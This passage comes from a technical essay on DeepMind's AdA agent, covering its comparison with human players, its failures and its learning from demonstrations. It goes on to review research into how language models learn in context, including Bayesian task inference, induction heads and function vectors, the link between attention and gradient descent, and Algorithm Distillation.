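| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score that AdA reached or exceeded on 80% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks, and the step from one trial to two brought a particularly large gain.

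The gains must come from AdA's memory, because its weights did not change and, in the last trial, its inputs about the remaining trials are the same however long the episode has been. AdA could use its memory to learn the hidden rules and try fewer wrong combinations, or merely to remember where the objects are and spend less time looking for them. Overall scores don't distinguish these kinds of learning, and the generator leaves some rules visible, so the evidence that AdA discovers rules has to come from individual tasks.

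Training on several trials did not make AdA worse at single attempts. Bauer and colleagues trained another agent in the same way but with only one trial per episode, and AdA's first-trial scores matched that agent's. Both agents may also have learned something during the first trial. For example, an agent that sees two objects vanish after five seconds can choose differently in the remaining time.

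### The comparison with people

For the 30 single-player probe tasks, the team recruited and paid 100 people from an internal crowdsourcing pool. Each player first completed a graded course of 23 practice tasks to learn the mouse and keyboard controls and how XLand works. Players saw the same first-person view as AdA, but at a higher resolution, along with the goal, any visible rules, their score and the time left. Before each trial, they saw how many trials remained and had unlimited time to read the goal and the rules.

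The program can clear AdA's memory between episodes, but people remember a task they have played. Each player therefore attempted each task in only one episode, of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. This means the scores for different numbers of trials at a task come from different people, though the same player might get eight trials at one task and two at the next. Each player also met the tasks in a different order, which averaged out the effect of earlier tasks on later ones, and the team kept similar tasks apart.

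This design required 100 × 30 = 3,000 episodes, or 20 for each of the 150 combinations of task and number of trials (30 tasks × 5 possible numbers of trials). Lost internet connections and other technical problems prevented players from completing 3.4% of the episodes, leaving an average of 19.3 per combination and at least 17 for each.

Some players also reported lag, because they were playing on remote servers. Lag can lower players' scores without slowing their learning, so the team compared people and AdA in two ways.

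The first comparison uses the median, over the 30 tasks, of each score divided by the reference agent's reward. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials. On most individual tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials.

The second comparison removes differences in overall level, so it can show who improves sooner but not who plays better. In the January 2023 version of the paper, the team divided each curve by its own highest value. For example, if AdA's median rose from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 and the players' median rose from 0.15 to 0.3 to 0.45, both curves would run from 0.33 to 0.67 to 1 after the division. The conference version, published later that year, also subtracts each curve's lowest value. AdA's curve then lies above the players', and Bauer and colleagues conclude from this that AdA improves on a timescale at least as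 short as people's.

### What "human-timescale" means

"Human timescale" refers to the number of attempts and minutes of play needed to improve at an unfamiliar task. Eight trials take between 80 seconds and 5 minutes 20 seconds in total. In that time, on the median probe task, AdA made about the same share of its eventual progress as people made of theirs.

The term "human timescale" describes how quickly AdA adapts to a new task and does not include its training. AdA trained for 100 billion steps and its teacher for 25 billion, about 530 years of simulated play in total. The human players had practised on 23 tasks and had a lifetime of experience handling objects, but AdA's fast learning depended on more practice in XLand than any person could complete.

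This result also doesn't mean that AdA can learn whatever people can. A median over 30 tasks hardly changes if a player fails completely at a few of them. All the tasks take place in AdA's training world, with familiar objects and kinds of rule. The team had also used AdA's scores on the probe tasks to choose its training settings.

Other differences favoured the human players. They could think between trials while the clock was stopped, and this time isn't counted in their minutes of play. They also remembered earlier probe tasks, some of which were variants of later ones.

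### Exploration, success and refinement

In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player needs a black cube. Bringing objects A and B together makes the cube, but bringing C and B together destroys both.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* illustrates AdA's behaviour with three trials of 20 seconds each:

| Trial | What happened | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AdA explored and ran into a dead end | 0 |
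| 2 | It found a solution | 13 |
| 3 | It carried out the solution more efficiently | 16 |

The rise from 13 to 16 means that AdA held the cube for longer.

Averages over many episodes show the same progression. With one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and finds either the solution or the dead end. With eight trials, its reward on the last trial is close to the reference agent's. It improves partly by succeeding more often and partly by succeeding sooner. Bauer and colleagues report seeing this pattern consistently across many of the probe tasks. They chose the recordings on the project's website to show common patterns of behaviour, and warn that not every episode looks like them.

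This is stronger evidence than the overall scores that AdA learns about the rules. An agent that remembered only the terrain would reach the objects faster but would destroy C and B as often as before. AdA avoids the dead end more reliably with practice, so it must remember something about what the objects do.

It is harder to tell how efficiently AdA learns. In the simplified version earlier, an ideal player could always succeed from the second trial on, and AdA took longer than that to approach the reference agent's performance. But the real task is much harder, so even an ideal player might need more than one failed trial to learn it.

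### Failures on both sides

AdA fails most clearly on a task called Spacer Tool. The player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting either one or touching it with the avatar's body destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third object. AdA can't solve this task, though people can. Bauer and colleagues point out that XLand's tasks hardly ever require using one object as a tool to move another.

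More trials would probably not have helped, since the reference agent also failed, even though it had trained on the task itself. The agents probably never happened to push one object with another, so they never got a reward that could reinforce doing so, whereas people already know that they can push things with a stick.

AdA and the reference agent also failed at Transform to Transport, which has the same restriction. The player has to turn one of the objects into something safe to carry, move it, and turn it back.

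AdA solved Small Workstation, All Rules Visible, but people did not. Eight objects lie near the player on top of a high plateau. The player has to trigger five rules, some more than once, and a clumsy push can send an object over the edge. The team thinks people failed because the task requires complex control, which lag would have made even harder. Since the rules are visible, AdA's advantage was probably in handling objects rather than discovering rules.

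Besides its best results, the team published videos of tasks that it had picked because AdA fails at them or hardly improves.

### Two players

Bauer and colleagues trained a separate, larger agent for cooperative tasks, in which both players have the same goal. Half of its training tasks had two players. For these, the researchers picked the agent's partner at random from a pool that began with a player acting at random, and they added a copy of the learning agent to the pool every 500 million steps.

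When two copies of the finished agent played together, their scores improved with more trials on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. One of the probe tasks, Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, separates the players with an opaque wall. They have to pass three objects across it in a particular order, and some of the other objects can't be moved. The pair got better at this with more trials, although training had not rewarded cooperation itself.

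To measure the benefit of a capable partner, the team selected 216 tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of the agent scored much higher than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. The team concludes that the copies divided the work. However, a random partner can do harm, for instance by triggering a dead end, so some of the difference may come from avoiding that harm. A third condition with a partner that stood still would have been useful. The paired agents were also identical, and they may find it easier to coordinate with each other than with a stranger.

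### Learning from a demonstration

The demonstrations tested whether AdA could use experience it had not produced itself. The reference agent controlled the avatar in the first trial, and AdA took over from the second trial on. AdA had never trained with an expert in control. The procedure resembles giving a language model a worked example in its prompt.

On the median probe task, AdA did worse in the second trial than the demonstrator had in the first, but better than when it had played the first trial itself. It kept this advantage at every number of trials tested. A demonstration lowered AdA's scores on only one of the 30 tasks.

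How much it helped depended on what AdA had to remember:

| Probe task | What the solution requires | Effect of the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation: Hold Up High | A short, simple path | Helped |
| Same Signature: Match Colours | One rule | Perfect score |
| Same Signature: Three Steps | Three rules | AdA remembered only some of them |
| Irreversible Production | Three rules, with the objects for the last one close together | Optimal behaviour |
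| Navigation: Find the Cube | A long, winding path | No improvement |

In Match Colours, AdA normally tried several objects before it found the right rule, but after a demonstration it triggered that rule straight away. It usually did the same in tasks whose solution involved one or two rules. Destroy to Protect was an exception. The player has to get rid of a black sphere before making the goal object, and AdA did not seem to remember that step. When the solution involved three or more rules, AdA usually used the ones it remembered and then went back to exploring.

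Small mistakes could also make a demonstration less useful. In the Small Workstation tasks, the demonstrator moved cleanly between the objects, but AdA knocked some out of place and then faced a situation the demonstration had not included.

The team repeated the experiment on six tasks with a human expert in control of the first trial. In Hold Up High and in Object Permanence: Yellow Cube, AdA came close to the best possible score and did better than the expert. To do this, it must have used something the demonstration revealed, such as where the goal was, and found a faster way to get there instead of copying the expert's movements exactly.

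Human demonstrations did not enable AdA to do anything it couldn't already do in Spacer Tool, Transform to Transport or Navigation: Find the Cube with Teaser, a winding-path task in which the player can see the goal object at the start. Bauer and colleagues suggest that these tasks may be too different from AdA's training tasks. The length of the demonstration is another likely obstacle in the winding-path task.

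### The yellow cube

In Yellow Cube, the player can see the goal, a yellow cube, at the start. After a short walk the path divides, and by then the yellow cube is out of sight to the right. A black cube is to the left. A companion task uses the same world but makes the black cube the goal.

AdA did well when it had to find the black cube, but when it had to find the yellow one, it did much worse if it had few trials. It tended to explore only the left path for several trials in a row without getting any reward. After one human demonstration, it reliably went right as soon as it took control.

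AdA's goal input specified a yellow cube in every trial, so it had the information it needed from the start. But it had picked up a habit in training that persisted despite this information and several failures. Bauer and colleagues suggest that AdA may prefer either black cubes or objects on its left. The two tasks can't separate these explanations because the black cube is on the left in both. Testing AdA in a mirror image of the same world would separate them.

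A demonstration can therefore correct a bad habit, even though it doesn't teach a missing skill. AdA already knew how to walk to a cube and hold it, but it didn't try the other path on its own.

### One trial or eight

AdA's inputs include the number of trials remaining, so it could explore more when it has more trials left. To test whether it does, Bauer and colleagues compared its first-trial scores on the test tasks in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. The scores were almost identical.

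If exploring reduced immediate reward, as in the earlier choice between a safe option and an unknown one, an agent with eight trials should often have given up some reward in the first trial. AdA's scores showed no sign that it did.

One of the team's two possible readings is that AdA's behaviour is already optimal for XLand 2.0. For instance, exploring carries no penalty in the probe task 3 Spheres Jumbled, which works like the earlier three-sphere room.

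Alternatively, training may have failed to teach AdA to make sacrifices. Nothing in its training rewarded them directly, and the discount factor may have led it to give too little weight to later rewards.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, lean towards the second reading. They suggest that AdA's success might depend on tasks that never require giving up reward to explore. They did not test AdA, but their experiments with smaller agents show how training can discourage exploration. They overstate AdA's result when they write that it always maximised the reward of the current trial, since two policies can differ and still earn the same score.

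One experiment used a bandit problem with 100 presses. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms gave 0 on average, but the best of them gave more than 0.5. Four out of five RL² agents learned to press only the first arm, earning exactly 50 in total. Thompson sampling, the standard method described earlier, averaged 123.3. When Norman and Clune reduced the first arm's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well.

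They explain the failure by the order in which an agent acquires its skills. An untrained agent that finds a good arm doesn't reliably return to it, so exploring lowers its total reward and training teaches it to explore less. Once it stops exploring, it has no chance to learn how to use a discovery. This problem doesn't depend on discounting, so AdA could have had it even if later rewards had counted in full.

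Norman and Clune avoid this problem by training two policies. One tries to get as much reward as it can in a single trial. The other explores, and is trained according to how well the first policy does afterwards. Together, the two policies scored 127.7 on the same bandit problem. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, a paper on language models that look up information, describes another option, which is to ignore the rewards from selected exploratory attempts during training.

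Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that an agent trained only to earn reward can learn to explore without a separate exploration reward if its environment has recurring structure, it has a memory, and its training credits early actions for much later rewards. AdA meets the first two conditions, but its discount factor reduces the credit early actions get for later rewards, especially in long trials.

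The published scores can't show which reading is right, because they cover the whole test set and don't separate out tasks where exploring takes time away from reaching the goal. One of the probe tasks, Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut, would make a better test. The player can follow a visible chain of rules to the goal or spend time looking for a hidden rule that gets there faster. With one trial, the search may take more time than the shortcut saves, but with eight, the player could use the shortcut several times. If AdA searched equally hard in both cases, the second reading would become more likely.

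The same question affects how to interpret AdA's match with the single-trial specialist. An agent willing to sacrifice early reward for information should sometimes lose to a specialist on the first trial, so keeping its full first-trial ability may not be purely an advantage.

### How far behaviour supports "hypothesis-driven exploration"

The paper credits AdA with "hypothesis-driven exploration". Strictly, this would mean that AdA keeps track of several possible rules, chooses actions that help tell them apart and drops the rules that the results contradict. But AdA could produce similar recordings with a simpler procedure, in which it tries a pair of objects, then repeats the pair if it works and avoids it if it fails. This is still learning, but it only requires remembering what each pair did.

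The two procedures differ when a result rules out something the agent has not tried. In the easier version of Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA can see that the right pair and the fatal pair share one object. Suppose there are eight different objects, which form 28 pairs, and the first two that AdA brings together vanish. The simple procedure rules out only that pair, leaving 27. But the right pair must contain exactly one of the two objects that vanished, so only 12 pairs remain possible. An agent that tested hypotheses would choose among those 12 in the next trial, and counting AdA's choices over many runs would show whether it does.

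Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Alchemy, the game of stones and potions whose hidden rules inspired XLand 2.0. They built two artificial players that updated their beliefs about the potions after every result. Only one was programmed with the fact that potions come in pairs with opposite effects. The trained agent's choices were closer to those of the player without this information, although the pairs had existed in all the agent's training tasks. When the researchers gave the agent an ideal observer's beliefs as an extra input, its choices were closer to those of the player with the information.

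In Alchemy, the agent's actions revealed most of the hidden rules, but it made no use of them. AdA does better, improving in later trials and learning to avoid dead ends. However, its scores compare it with an agent that had practised the tasks, not with an ideal observer that starts without knowing the rules, so they show how much AdA eventually gained from its experiments but not how much it could have learned from each one.

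AdA's search for the yellow cube is a counterexample to at least a broad version of the claim that it tests hypotheses. AdA kept going back to the left path after finding nothing there, whereas an agent testing hypotheses about the cube's location should have lost confidence in that path. The fair conclusion is that AdA often explores in a structured way and uses the results, but habits from training can override the evidence.

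Better behavioural tests could narrow down the procedure AdA follows, but they would not show how the network carries it out. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* objected that the findings it described were not evidence about the internal structure of models. The same objection applies to AdA's scores. Two networks could both restrict themselves to the right 12 pairs, one by representing the possible rules and the other by using learned shortcuts. Telling them apart would require examining their activations, as Mikulik and colleagues did with much smaller networks.

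## 2020 to 2026: how language models learn in context, compared with AdA

DeepMind designed AdA's training to reward learning within an episode. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet it can also learn from examples in its prompt. Since 2020, researchers have tried to explain why predicting text rewards this ability, and what a network computes when it learns from a prompt. Their answers also bear on whether AdA learns the same way.

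### Inferring a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary documents are coherent. A biography usually remains a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model can predict the rest better if it infers what kind of document it has been given. A few-shot prompt calls for the same inference. In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

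The ideal prediction averages over the tasks that the prompt might represent:

p(next | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(next | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each task given the prompt so far. Suppose there are only two candidates, stating nationalities and stating occupations, and that occupations are nine times as common in the pretraining text. Suppose also that the correct nationality has a probability of 0.8 under the first task and 0.1 under the second. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of nationalities by 8:

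| Examples | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Nothing in this calculation teaches the model Marie Curie's nationality. The examples only identify which of its existing abilities to use.

Prompts, however, differ from the documents in the pretraining data. In a biography, an occupation often follows a nationality, but in the prompt another person's name follows it. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, as long as each example provides more evidence about the task than these unusual transitions obscure. The proof assumes that the pretraining data include the task and that the model fits those data exactly. They tested the theory only on a small artificial dataset, where both transformers and recurrent networks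 learned in context. Larger models learned in context better even when they predicted the pretraining data no better, which the theory does not explain.

The formula describes an ideal predictor. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into its distance from that predictor and an uncertainty that no model could avoid. Only a longer context reduces the second part. The first-trial limit of 1/3 in AdA's three-sphere room comes from this kind of uncertainty.

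### Which data produce in-context learning

A model could also answer from its weights, so something must make the context useful to it. To find out what, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. But in "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could copy the label from there. Chan and colleagues then tested the network on new characters with randomly assigned labels.

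Training on more bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened learning in the weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. With 1,600 characters, learning in the weights was much slower even when Chan and colleagues compared networks that had seen each character equally often, so fewer exposures to each character can't explain the difference. Giving a character several possible labels, but only one within each sequence, also improved in-context learning. In some runs, in-context learning appeared early and then declined as the network came to rely on its weights. Both kinds of learning coexisted when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are distributed in natural language.

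AdA's training has similar properties by design. Each episode repeats one set of rules, the pool contains a great many sets, and tasks that look identical can have different rules. Chan and colleagues' results therefore support the earlier explanation of why agents did better with the larger task pool.

Recurrent networks with as many weights as the transformers failed to learn in context from Chan and colleagues' data, much as the plain GRU failed in XLand 2.0. Recurrent networks did learn in context from Xie and colleagues' data, so attention makes this kind of learning easier but is not necessary for it.

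### Copying heads and task vectors

An attention layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that one type, the induction head, accounts for most in-context learning.

Ignoring the colon, "spoon" follows "mipple" in the made-up prompt from the first section, and "mipple" appears again at the end. A head in an early layer has added information about the preceding token to each token's record, so the record for "spoon" also contains "mipple". When "mipple" comes up again, the induction head in a later layer finds the record that contains it, which is the one for "spoon", and raises that word's probability. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training.

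Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, during a short period in which the models also became much better at using context. When changes to the network's design shifted when the heads formed, the improvement shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the proposal that induction heads explain in-context learning required them to match similar items as well as identical ones.

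Yin and Steinhardt (2025) revised earlier conclusions by studying larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, they compared induction heads with heads that produce function vectors. A function vector is a set of activations that represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. To find the heads that produce function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples became useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

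They studied 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced it little more than removing random heads did, as long as the top function-vector heads were kept. The earlier study had instead measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.

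Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that may link the two types. They complete patterns of abstract variables instead of particular words, and their output resembles function vectors.

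Copying still matters when the task is to continue a repeated pattern. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial sequences when every induction head was removed. A model with 3 billion weights did badly but stayed above chance. Some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt controlled for in their comparison.

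Function vectors fit the idea of inferring a hidden task, since the network condenses the examples into a representation of the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that information identifying the task is present through most of the context, but that a representation that can make the model perform the task appears only at certain key tokens.

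### Gradient descent inside the network

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention can also fit a new rule to examples, which is a less limited kind of learning than selecting a known task. The paper describes how an attention layer can produce the result of one step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, while the layer's own weights stay fixed.

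Suppose the examples are pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, related by y = Wx with W unknown. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the prediction for a new input x to

prediction = (η/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ · x) yᵢ

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. This is almost the attention formula from the first section, with x as the query, xᵢ as the keys and yᵢ as the contents. The one difference is that the layer uses the products directly, without converting them into shares that add up to 1. This variant is called linear attention.

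Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The formula gives 0.4/2 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 6, which is correct, because each output is twice its input. (I chose the step size to make this exact. One step usually gets only part of the way.)

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems of this type, it learned the same calculation, including a good step size. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent. The team called such networks mesa-optimizers and proposed that language models learn in context by similar means, though they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

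Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the networks in these experiments trained only on example pairs from the kind of problem used in the test, whereas language models train on text. They also object that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the query and key weights in the language model LLaMA-7B to be zero, when far fewer are even close to zero. Finally, the construction needs a weight that depends on the number of examples, and they note that nobody has explained how a network with fixed weights would set it.

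Shen and colleagues' other main objection is that LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when they rearranged the examples. A gradient step computed from all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, so this rules out an exact match with that form of gradient descent. It also counts against exact Bayesian inference from independent examples, where order should not matter either.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even for simple numerical problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a faster method that also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on these problems failed once the distribution of prompts changed, which should not have happened if they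 had learned a standard fitting method.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from large models. It applied real gradient steps to the weights of current models as they read a document. Models with ordinary attention reduced their prediction error by 5–20%. Hybrid models that include linear attention reduced theirs by less than 1%, apparently because their recurrent memory already does what the gradient steps do. This fits von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which requires linear attention. It also suggests that ordinary attention, which AdA uses, does this less completely.

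### Tests of Bayes' rule in real models

If language models infer hidden tasks, they should update probabilities roughly according to Bayes' rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested this with biased coins. The models often started with poor priors but adjusted to the observed flips in a broadly Bayesian way.

Language models do worse on harder problems. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that when a model gathers information by asking questions, its beliefs often conflict with answers already in its prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on Twenty Questions and on invented protein worlds in which a program could calculate the correct probabilities. Models that answered directly generally violated Bayes' rule, while those that first wrote out their reasoning computed the exact probabilities in the simpler protein worlds and stayed consistent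 over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they could also closely approximate probabilities that have no exact formula.

These results concern different processes. A model that predicts the next flip updates its estimate in its activations, while a model that writes out Bayes' rule does much of the calculation in text, which becomes part of its context. AdA can update only in its activations because it can't write notes to itself.

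As of late 2026, the evidence does not support a single algorithm behind in-context learning in language models. Training to predict text pushes them to infer the task, which they do approximately, partly through function vectors and partly by copying. Attention can implement gradient descent, but this has not been shown to be how language models learn in context.

### The sense in which both are Bayesian

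Training penalises a language model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in the data. Those frequencies follow the averaging formula, as the frequency of 5/6 followed from the mixture of fair and two-headed coins.

AdA is trained to maximise reward, but the Bayes-optimal policy described earlier depends on the same quantity, the probability of each task given everything observed so far. Each type of training therefore favours a network whose activations carry that information, but doesn't guarantee it.

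Models trained on the two objectives also use the posterior differently. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that the left button is the better one, and one press remains. A model trained to predict an expert who knows the better button should give "left" a probability of 0.6. A program that samples its action from this prediction picks the better button 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. An agent trained on reward should always press left, which is right 60% of the time.

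### Point by point

The table compares AdA with a language model that has only been through pretraining:

| | Language model | AdA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training signal | The actual next token, at every position | Reward, often absent for a whole trial, plus a teacher's action probabilities early on |
| Source of training data | Mostly text that people had already written | AdA's own actions |
| Reward in the context | None in an ordinary few-shot prompt | The previous reward, at every step |
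| Information about the task | The writer of the prompt supplies it | AdA has to find it |
| Prior knowledge | Languages, facts and tasks from a vast range of text | Movement in 3D, and XLand's objects and types of rule |
| Goal | The model infers it from the prompt | AdA receives it as an input |

The last row points to a difference in what each system has to work out. With the nationality prompt, the model already has the facts and has to infer the task. In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's input specifies the goal exactly, but AdA has to find out which objects make the black cube. A prompt can also supply new facts, as the "mipple" example does, but the prompt's writer still chooses them.

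AdA's training signal carries much less information than a language model's. A language model is shown the correct next word after each prediction, but a failed trial doesn't show AdA what would have worked. This is why AdA needed a curriculum and, for the larger networks, a teacher. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* presents the agent as a step towards a reinforcement-learning counterpart of pretrained language models, but AdA had to generate its training data by acting, and that data changed as it learned.

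Language models have broader training than AdA, since written text covers far more of the tasks people care about than XLand does. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that in-context learning cannot work on tasks wholly unrelated to those in training, so this breadth is an advantage. AdA could not work out that one object can push another, an idea that appears in many texts. But text describes such actions without giving a model practice at performing them.

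Whether a system learns to seek information depends partly on how it is trained. In the bandit described earlier, the eleventh arm pays little but reveals the best arm. An expert who already knows the best arm never presses the eleventh, so a model that imitates such experts doesn't learn to press it. An agent trained with reward can learn to do so. A model can also learn to explore by imitating people or agents who are still learning, which is the idea behind later work on recorded learning histories.

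### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Imitation causes another problem when the expert knows something that the imitator does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which do not include what the expert was told.

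In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize. As predictions about the expert, these are correct. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

p(prize in 1 | expert opened 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

When the model acts for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens box 1 or box 2 at random. If it opens box 1, its context is identical to a recording in which the expert opened box 1, and it predicts a prize with certainty before observing the contents. The true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, but only the expert's choice depended on that location.

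The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which can affect what happens next but carries no information about its hidden causes. For a task θ, an action a and an outcome o, the two updates are:

treating the action as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The correct update omits p(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken action a in task θ. In the box example, the probability of a prize in box 1 then stays at 1/2 until the model looks inside.

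Looking does not always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also describe a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fallible expert presses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator presses arm 3 and gets nothing. These are the resulting probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

| How the imitator treats its own press | Before | After one failure |
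| --- | --- | --- |
| As evidence | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The first imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 after the failure, because it counts the press as six-to-one evidence for the arm and the missing payout as only three-to-one evidence against it. In three published runs of 20 presses each, an imitator of this type settled on the best arm in one run and mostly repeated a wrong arm in the other two. With the intervention rule, the imitator moved towards the best arm in all three runs.

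Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the agent generates its own training data. An agent that opens boxes at random finds a prize half the time and a frog the other half, so it learns to expect a prize half the time. Its actions never reflect the expert's hidden knowledge. Likewise, the belief update for AdA's ideal policy, given earlier, includes only the probability of the outcome, not of the action. AdA's teacher did not reintroduce the problem, because it received the same observations as AdA and had no access to hidden rules.

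Ortega and colleagues propose another solution, called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and an expert who knows the task then reveals what the right action would have been. Training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability, but the model's history contains the action it took itself. This requires an expert who can respond during training. Recordings are not enough, because if the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens after opening box 2. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

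Language models have the same difficulty whenever they continue text that they partly wrote. In pretraining documents, a confident statement often reflects something the writer knew. If a model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the guess becomes part of the context, and the model may treat it as evidence about the menu. The effect should be small when the rest of the context is informative and larger when it is ambiguous.

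When AdA was shown a demonstration, the demonstrator had already practised the task, so its choices were evidence about the hidden rules. AdA had trained only on its own actions, which carried no such evidence, so it had little reason to learn to infer anything from a choice beyond its visible results. This may be one reason it failed to retain some demonstrated steps, such as getting rid of the black sphere in Destroy to Protect, although limited memory could also explain these failures.

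### One mechanism or two?

AdA and language models could share a mechanism for learning in context. Training pushes both to work out which task they face, and both do better with attention and with tasks too varied to memorise. AdA can also use a demonstration much as a language model uses a worked example. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothesis that early agents of this kind identified a similar training task and then acted as though they were in it. This closely resembles Xie and colleagues' account of prompts. The survey counts AdA among later agents that generalise better, for reasons that remain unexplained.

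If AdA and language models share this mechanism, AdA's network should contain something like function vectors. A researcher could average the network's activations over episodes in which AdA had discovered a particular rule, then add that average to its activations at the start of a new episode. AdA should then go straight to the right pair of objects on the first trial. Removing the heads that produce these activations should eliminate most of the improvement across trials but leave walking and lifting intact.

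The case for two mechanisms rests on exploration. A few-shot prompt only requires a model to interpret evidence, while AdA's training also rewards actions for the information they produce, at least when the benefit comes soon enough. If so, the activations that guide AdA's next experiment should be separable from those that store earlier results. Damage to the activations that guide experiments would make AdA explore less systematically but leave it able to use a demonstration. A language model given a written record of AdA's experiments should be able to infer the rules, but it should be poor at choosing the next experiment unless its training had rewarded that skill.

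It seems most plausible that AdA and language models interpret evidence in similar ways but obtain it differently, which would make the two cases compatible. The support for this reading comes from their behaviour and training objectives, not from a comparison of their circuits. The difference in exploration may be smaller than the objectives suggest, since AdA's first-trial scores gave little sign that it had learned to give up reward for information.

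## 2022 to 2026: learning to reinforcement-learn from recorded data, and open reimplementations

AdA learned to explore because exploration sometimes led to reward in training. A transformer can also acquire trial-and-error learning without earning any reward itself, if it is trained on recordings of agents that are still learning. DeepMind researchers demonstrated this in October 2022, three months before the AdA paper.

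### Algorithm Distillation

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, has three steps:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks. A program saves each agent's whole history, from its first clumsy trials to its last expert ones.
2. A transformer learns to predict the recorded agent's next action from a stretch of history that covers several trials.
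3. With its weights frozen, the transformer acts in a new task. Its context starts empty and fills up with its own observations, actions and rewards.

The second step reduces the same kind of penalty as language model training, applied to actions a instead of words:

L(W) = − Σ over tasks, Σ over steps t, log P_W( a(t) | history before t, o(t) )

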